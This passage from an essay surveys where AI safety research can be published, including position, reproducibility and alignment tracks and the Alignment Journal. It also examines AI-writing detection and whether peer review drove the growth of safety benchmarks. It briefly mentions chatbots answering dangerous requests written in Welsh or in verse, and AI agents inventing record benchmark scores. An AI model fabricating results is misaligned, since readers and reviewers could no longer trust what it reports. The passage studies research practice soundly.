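The track's stated aims were welcoming from the start, but it was very hard to get into. In its first year, it received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 it considered, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The chairs accepted few papers so that each would get more attention. They also passed over some excellent papers because these needed specialized knowledge that might limit the discussion, which would count against a paper whose threat model only security experts can follow. Authors could not reply to reviewers directly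 and filled in a survey instead. After complaints, the chairs recommended a higher acceptance rate for later years. The 2026 call welcomes specialist topics and gives authors a week to discuss their reviews.

ICML also publishes position papers in its proceedings, and gave the one by Ball and Hackemann an award in 2026. But that paper dealt with existing uses of alignment methods, so the award is weak evidence of how ICML would now treat an argument about future systems.

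### Tracks for replication and alignment

The reproducibility track at NeurIPS, the most prominent conference in the field, accepts confirmations, partial replications and failed replications. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes the track as the latest attempt to make such work more rewarding, after a stand-alone conference at Princeton in 2025.

Authors must first get the paper into TMLR with a reproducibility certification, which requires more than a simple check, such as new baselines or ablations. NeurIPS then mainly checks that the paper fits the track. Authors present the paper in Sydney, but it does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. This is a weaker reward than the NeurIPS paper that Vanschoren and Yeung offered dataset builders.

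The track also covers only claims from papers that leading conferences and journals have published since 2025. Safety researchers publish much of their work elsewhere, so a replication of an experiment from Anthropic's website or the Alignment Forum would not qualify. Neither would a new test of the 2022 study of GPT-2 small. TMLR might publish either one, but without the NeurIPS presentation.

AAAI has a special track on alignment, defined by subject. One paper in its proceedings presents AURA, a "risk-aware" alignment technique for language models (AAAI, 2026). New techniques already fit the main tracks. A special track can recruit reviewers who know the subject, but it helps researchers who write threat models only if those reviewers also accept arguments as contributions.

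The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions on 22 October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). A paper must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It can present a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The journal also calls for more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the authors can explain.

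Besides being correct, the paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, a much higher standard than TMLR's. It also needs to do more than describe what was found inside a model. The list of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small would probably not qualify without a formal claim about what such a list can establish. Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, which seems a better fit.

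The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of its early submissions, is about AI systems that approve each other's actions. The journal is too new to show how editors will apply the criteria. As with the workshops, a few people do much of the work. Seth Lazar, one of the journal's senior editors, also co-chaired the NeurIPS position track in 2026, and Victoria Krakovna, who helped run SafeML, advises the journal.

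### What still has no home

Together, these venues now cover conceptual arguments, replications, many negative results and detailed studies of one model. A threat model paper that only describes a danger is still hard to publish. NeurIPS defines position papers as arguments about what should be done, and TMLR asks for evidence. The Alignment Journal would require a substantial conceptual advance, and for now it is unlikely to review papers on security engineering or governance. The easiest solution is to add a recommendation, which may be harmless but is not the paper's purpose.

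The student who found that a popular chatbot answers dangerous requests in Welsh could submit the result to TMLR, since it would interest other researchers. The Alignment Journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in leading systems, but its editors would probably want to know what the flaw shows about other models.

Dangerous findings have no good venue. TMLR makes a submission public as soon as its editor has assigned reviewers, and the Alignment Journal requires a public preprint. A student who found a flaw that a company could fix would have to wait for the fix before submitting. A team with a finding about biological weapons, for which no fix exists, could submit only a version without the sensitive details.

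### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to add a track for refutations and critiques, which would go beyond replication. Some misleading papers replicate perfectly. For example, several teams predicted that language models would deteriorate quickly if trained on text from earlier models. They assumed that each new model would train only on the previous model's output. When other researchers mixed that output with real data, they found little or no deterioration. The original measurements were correct, but they didn't support the conclusion about what would happen in practice.

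Another example comes from alignment research. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers and a scoring model, trained on people's preferences, picks one. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far this moves the chatbot from its original behaviour:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

Others used the formula to study what happens when a system is tuned too closely to the scoring model. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the distance. If a chatbot always writes the same answer, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing, so the true distance is 0, while the formula gives about 1.84. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether using the correct distance would change the results of those studies. Anyone who checked could submit the work to TMLR, but the studies are too old for the NeurIPS reproducibility track.

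The proposal would also let researchers criticize their own papers and take part in the review when others criticize their work. Taking part in the review would protect them against mistaken attacks, though it might also let a famous team wear down a junior critic. The case for a separate track is weaker than it was in 2025, because NeurIPS now invites critiques of benchmarks in its Evaluations and Datasets track and the Alignment Journal invites refutations. But neither attaches the criticism to the original paper, so a reader who downloads that paper may never see the criticism.

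### Credits for reviewers

The new criteria depend on reviewers who are willing to spend time on a paper. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026), an ICML position paper, proposes a currency called OpenReview Points that would work across conferences. Reviewers might earn 1 point for a review, 2 for an emergency review and 3 more for an outstanding reviewer award. They could spend 5 points to turn down a review assignment, 10 to exempt a co-author from reviewing or 100 on free registration. An author with a disputed paper could spend 50 points on an additional expert reviewer, who would receive those points.

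Spending points on an expert would help unusual safety papers most, but the people who write them may not have enough points. Someone who reviews four papers at each of three conferences a year earns 12 points, so saving enough for one expert would take more than four years. The point values are only illustrations, and a conference could require fewer points for an expert.

A bigger difficulty is that a reviewer who only glances at the results table earns the same point as one who checks the proof. In Liu and colleagues' model, a reward changes reviewers' habits only if it goes to careful reviewing. Zhong would also give points for good behaviour such as starting a discussion, and to authors for detailed feedback on the reviews they receive. But somebody would have to judge which reviews deserve points, and authors tend to prefer favourable ones.

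### Cheap papers

One objection to looser criteria is that they invite low-effort papers, which AI has made very easy to produce. A position paper needs no data or experiments, so a chatbot can write something that resembles one in minutes.

For its 2026 position track, NeurIPS required people to write the papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. It then ran submissions to two of its tracks through the AI detector Pangram:

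| Submissions | At least half of the text flagged | All of the text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |

The position track has the higher share in both years, which fits the objection. But the share of papers with at least half their text flagged also rose almost eightfold in the other track, where authors usually have to produce data or code.

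The number of position papers with less than half of their text flagged fell from at least 383 in 2025 to about 286 in 2026. Many people who would once have written their own papers had probably started to let AI do it.

Pangram normally judges passages of 250 to 350 words. To avoid condemning a whole passage for a few sentences, the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers flagged throughout fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. They based their decisions on the shorter passages:

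| Share of text flagged | Further grounds | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several single-author papers, or already had another paper rejected this way | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had followed the rule |

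The chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions, or 18.4%, before review. For another 123, they required a version history by 15 June that showed what the authors had written before and after using AI.

The chairs argued that AI-written text often departs from what its authors meant, and that reviewers then have to check it. They rejected the papers for how the authors had written them, so the numbers do not show how many contained bad arguments.

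In a small test on ten passages from papers written before ChatGPT, Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers. All of them scored at least 70%, but only seven reached 90%. The thresholds therefore seem more likely to let an AI-written paper through than to reject a human one, although ten examples are too few to be sure.

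After the rejections, between 668 and 791 papers were still left, depending on the appeals. The year before, the chairs had 496 papers, needed many emergency reviewers and missed their deadline.

TMLR limits authors instead, in response to the 13-fold rise in its single-author submissions. Each author has an annual quota. A single-author paper uses half of it and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each author's quota, so someone who has submitted one paper alone can still join four nine-author papers. Rejected papers also count towards the quota. Reviewers and editors get double the quota, a simple version of the reward that Zhong wants.

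Zhong doubts that such limits achieve much. The busiest author at ICLR 2025 was on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. Zhong expects that under a strict cap, teams would drop minor co-authors and submit the same papers. This objection applies less to TMLR, because a sole author has no co-author to drop. That author could add friends who did none of the work to use less of their own submission budget, but this would also use some of the friends' budgets.

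The Alignment Journal's published policies include no quota. Jess Riedel, one of its managing editors, expects editors to reject poor submissions by hand at first, whether or not AI wrote them, and leaves open how soon they will need automated tools.

Demanding better scores would not keep out low-effort papers either, because AI agents can invent a record score as easily as an argument, as Jiang and colleagues' test showed. ICLR, which has kept its ordinary criteria, is also restricting submissions. For 2027, it allows each author at most one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. It attributes much of the recent growth in submissions to such papers.

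None of these limits would stop the student from submitting one unusual paper a year. The rule on AI writing is a greater risk, particularly for researchers who write in a second language and keep no version history. It could also exclude good work. Arditi and colleagues point out that an OpenAI model recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and mathematicians verified the result. TMLR is less strict. It allows AI assistance and says only that a fully AI-generated paper is unlikely to meet its criteria "at least with current AI systems".

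The larger threat to unusual safety work is the loss of reviewers' time. Reviewers who have to read dozens of pages of fluent nonsense have less patience for a strange but careful argument, and may fall back on scores even if the venue's criteria don't require them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening. TMLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so a researcher could count how often its reviewers still ask for a better score and check whether that has become more common since AI-written submissions arrived.

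## How much of the change review norms explain

Critics of benchmark culture often say that it changes what researchers do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that even the researchers who care most about preventing harm will probably have to translate that aim into something benchmarks can measure. If peer review is the main reason, its effect should be visible in who writes benchmarks and when.

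Safety researchers could have moved towards benchmarks by writing more of them or by reporting more benchmark scores in other work. Writing benchmarks is fairly rare. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases for benchmark papers on three problems with language models: jailbreaks, false statements, and instructions hidden in the text a model reads. They took other papers on the same problems from four online reading lists, which also included all the benchmark papers. For the two years after ChatGPT's release, they found 31 benchmark papers and 382 others, so benchmarks made up 7.5% of the total.

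Nearly all AI safety papers report scores. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers accepted to the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people.

### Rival explanations

At least four other causes could have produced more safety benchmarks. Field-builders such as Hendrycks and Woodside recommended them on purpose. Funders paid for them, for example through the Center for AI Safety's prize competition. Companies and governments wanted to test models before release. Finally, capable chatbots made tests cheap to build, because anyone can write a list of questions and have a program send them to a model. These explanations predict different things:

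| Main cause | Who would write the most benchmarks | When benchmarks would increase |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | University researchers who need acceptances | After conferences change their rules |
| Deliberate field-building | People close to safety organizations | After those organizations start promoting benchmarks |
| Funding | Winners of grants and prizes | After calls for proposals |
| Tests before release | Companies and government testers, often without publishing | After they commit to testing |
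| Capable language models | Anyone with access to a model | Soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 |

The causes can also work together. Field-builders wanted to attract machine learning researchers, who like to compete on scores partly because reviewers reward it. Review norms could therefore influence a benchmark's design even if its creator did not care about getting a paper accepted. But Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that engineers need quick feedback on their ideas, and that would be true without peer review.

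Academics may have another motive for building benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes them as seeking citations and public use, while companies mainly want to show that their latest product is better. The desire for citations is easy to confuse with pressure from reviewers, but a preprint can earn citations without passing review. Benchmarks may not bring the extra citations academics hope for. Chu and colleagues found that benchmark papers collected more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than other safety papers did, but were not cited significantly more often.

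The funding explanation is the hardest to assess, because nobody seems to have matched safety benchmarks with the grants behind them.

### Who writes the benchmarks

If peer review is the main cause of the change, university researchers should write more benchmarks than company staff, whose jobs depend less on getting papers accepted. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides the company half of this comparison. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one category. The largest categories were better use of human feedback (31 papers), mechanistic interpretability (19) and robustness (10). Safety evaluations came fourth, with nine papers (11%).

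That share looks low, but there is no matching figure for universities. The category also covers tests of dangerous abilities, so a jailbreak benchmark might have been counted under robustness. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented on a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, that the collection missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Adding those papers would lower the share of evaluations further, unless evaluations were missing too. Delaney and colleagues considered reputation, regulation and usefulness to the company's products as reasons companies choose a topic, but did not list peer review.

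Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a language model to categorize 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 795 of them from six American universities and 383 from five companies. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on "testing and evaluation", while the universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias.

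This is roughly the opposite of what the review explanation predicts, but it is only weak evidence against that explanation because "testing and evaluation" includes much more than new benchmarks. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the companies' priorities, though they did not test either cause.

Company researchers may also care about acceptances more than the comparison assumes. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a company author has declined at five AI conferences, and suggests that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. In a comparison limited to conference papers, the company researchers may therefore be former academics.

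Staff who rarely submit papers would be a better comparison group, but little is known about them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Those in industry said their employers' safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. One suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity. The interviews covered how people use and maintain benchmarks, not peer review, and most participants came from the interviewers' own networks or social media.

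Even so, the interviews cast doubt on the idea that companies' need for tests explains the published benchmarks, since a company can meet that need privately. Google DeepMind, for example, has a safety team for evaluations and threat models, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In six years of main-track papers, Silva and Oduro found only 11 that were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities, though they left out the dataset tracks, where others may have appeared.

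### Whether the timing fits

NeurIPS opened its dataset track in 2021 and moved the track's papers into its main proceedings in 2022. If those changes were the main cause, the number of safety benchmarks should have risen soon afterwards and then grown with the track.

Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. The peak year was 2023, with 57, an increase of 307% on the year before. In 2024 the number fell by 18%, and in 2025 it fell more steeply. The counts for 2022 and 2024 in this table follow from those percentages:

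| Year | Safety benchmarks in the catalogue | Submissions to the NeurIPS dataset track |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 14 | 447 |
| 2023 | 57 | 987 |
| 2024 | about 47 | 1,820 |

The number of safety benchmarks quadrupled in 2023, while submissions to the track only slightly more than doubled. Something specific to safety or to language models must have added to whatever effect the track had. Solanke points to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the attention to safety that followed. In 2024 the two numbers moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if the track was causing the change in safety benchmarks.

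However, yearly totals cannot separate causes that arrived within months of each other. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the change to the NeurIPS proceedings and GPT-4, and a benchmark can take a year to build. Part of the decline after 2023 may also be an artefact, since a catalogue is more likely to miss recent benchmarks that few people have cited yet.

Safety research as a whole kept growing. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in the main tracks in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. This growth evidently did not depend on matching growth in benchmarks.

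Agent foundations, theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of these papers changed little, from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. Their share fell because many other researchers entered the field, mostly to work on language models. More capable models explain that growth more easily than a change in reviewers' taste does, although reviewers may have kept theory from growing too.

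A benchmark can also become a standard without reviewers' approval. In the catalogue, 36% of the benchmarks (apparently counting only those with a known venue) exist only as preprints, and one of them, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Reviewers may have rejected some of these preprints, so the 36% figure does not show that their authors ignored conferences.

### What researchers say about review

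The evidence that reviewers encourage researchers to report scores is more consistent, but it comes from interviews. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three participants from language technology said that reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models, and one called this a tradition. Participants who study how people use computers reported no such expectation, nor did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for proofs and other theoretical guarantees.

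These differences between fields fit the explanation based on review norms well, because researchers with access to the same models described different pressures. Silva and Oduro found a similar contrast in papers on AI ethics. Almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, which researchers can often treat mathematically, while those at two ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability. But authors choose where to submit, and someone with a paper on governance may pick an ethics conference because its audience is interested, regardless of how reviewers at NeurIPS would have judged it.

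Review may even discourage people from building benchmarks. A researcher interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) complained that papers without benchmark results get rejected, and that a paper presenting a new benchmark will probably be rejected too, because it doesn't propose a method. This put some students off building benchmarks. If that is typical, review leads researchers to use benchmarks more but build fewer new ones.

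The complaint needs some context. The NeurIPS dataset track does reject most submissions, but so does the main track.

None of these people is identified as a safety researcher. Some safety researchers, such as Nanda, have given individual accounts, but Nanda had finished his research before he decided to submit it. Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers about whether review changed what they worked on. Review plausibly led safety papers to include more scores, but so far there is little sign that it was the main reason people wrote safety benchmarks.

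### A study that could settle it

The counts above all leave out rejected submissions. ICLR publishes its rejected papers and their reviews on OpenReview, so a research team could compare them with the accepted ones.

The team would first collect every safety submission over several years and label each by its main contribution: a method, benchmark, case study, threat model, conceptual argument, negative result or replication. Silva and Oduro's coding scheme would be a good start, since it already separates benchmarks from formal theory, conceptual analysis and audits, and has a label for papers supported by argument alone. The people or models assigning labels should not see the review decisions, and should work from the first version submitted, since authors often add experiments in response to reviews.

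The team would need to choose a definition of safety in advance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes robustness. Silva and Oduro matched its papers with those from a study that uses a narrower definition. Of the 1,882 matched papers that *Mind the Gap!* classed as safety, only 27% also counted as safety under the narrower definition. The team could run its analysis with both definitions.

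To measure the effect of review norms, a study would compare reviewers' scores across types of contribution, and acceptance rates among papers with similar scores. The second comparison matters because area chairs' own preferences can affect which papers are accepted. ICML rejected a paper on misaligned AI that, according to Ngo, reviewers had liked.

One year of data would not be enough. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 submissions. If 6.4% were about safety, the share Silva and Oduro found among accepted papers in 2025, there were about 1,250. Suppose that 125 of these were benchmarks. At ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 27.4%, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates between benchmarks and other safety papers would be

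√(0.274 × 0.726 × (1/125 + 1/1,125)) ≈ 0.042

The 95% confidence interval would extend about 8 points either side of the measured difference. With only 25 conceptual arguments, it would extend almost 18 points, so even a large disadvantage could go unnoticed. Combining five similar years would reduce the margin to about 8 points.

The main confounder is quality, since the conceptual papers submitted may be weaker than the benchmark papers. Authors' experience also matters, because a famous group may write both more benchmarks and better papers. Withdrawn papers have to count as failures, since many authors withdraw after bad reviews. Good benchmarks may go to the NeurIPS dataset track, so the ones at ICLR could be worse than average.

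An experiment could separate the effect of a paper's framing from the effect of its quality. Researchers could write up the student's discovery, that a chatbot answers dangerous requests written in verse, in three versions. The first would be a close study of 40 transcripts, the second a benchmark of 1,000 requests with a results table, and the third a study of the same 1,000 requests with no leaderboard or comparison of methods. Each reviewer would receive one version at random. The third version is needed because the benchmark contains more evidence than the close study. With enough papers tested this way, a difference in scores between the second and third versions would be due to the framing.

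Even a clear preference among reviewers would not prove that researchers respond to it. A study could test this by following rejected papers to their next submission and checking whether authors added the benchmark or baseline that reviewers had asked for. This would measure how review changes papers, but not how it changes which projects researchers choose.

To test whether review norms caused the change, a study could follow researchers who move between universities and companies, as Strauss and colleagues say experts constantly do. If the same people wrote fewer benchmarks once they no longer needed acceptances, review would be a more convincing cause. But a new job also brings a new manager, more computing power and access to unreleased models, any of which could change what someone works on. Researchers could also compare what authors submit to the NeurIPS track with what they submit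 to ICML and ICLR, before and after the track widened its scope in 2026. Neither method would cover people who never wrote up their ideas, so researchers would have to ask them directly.
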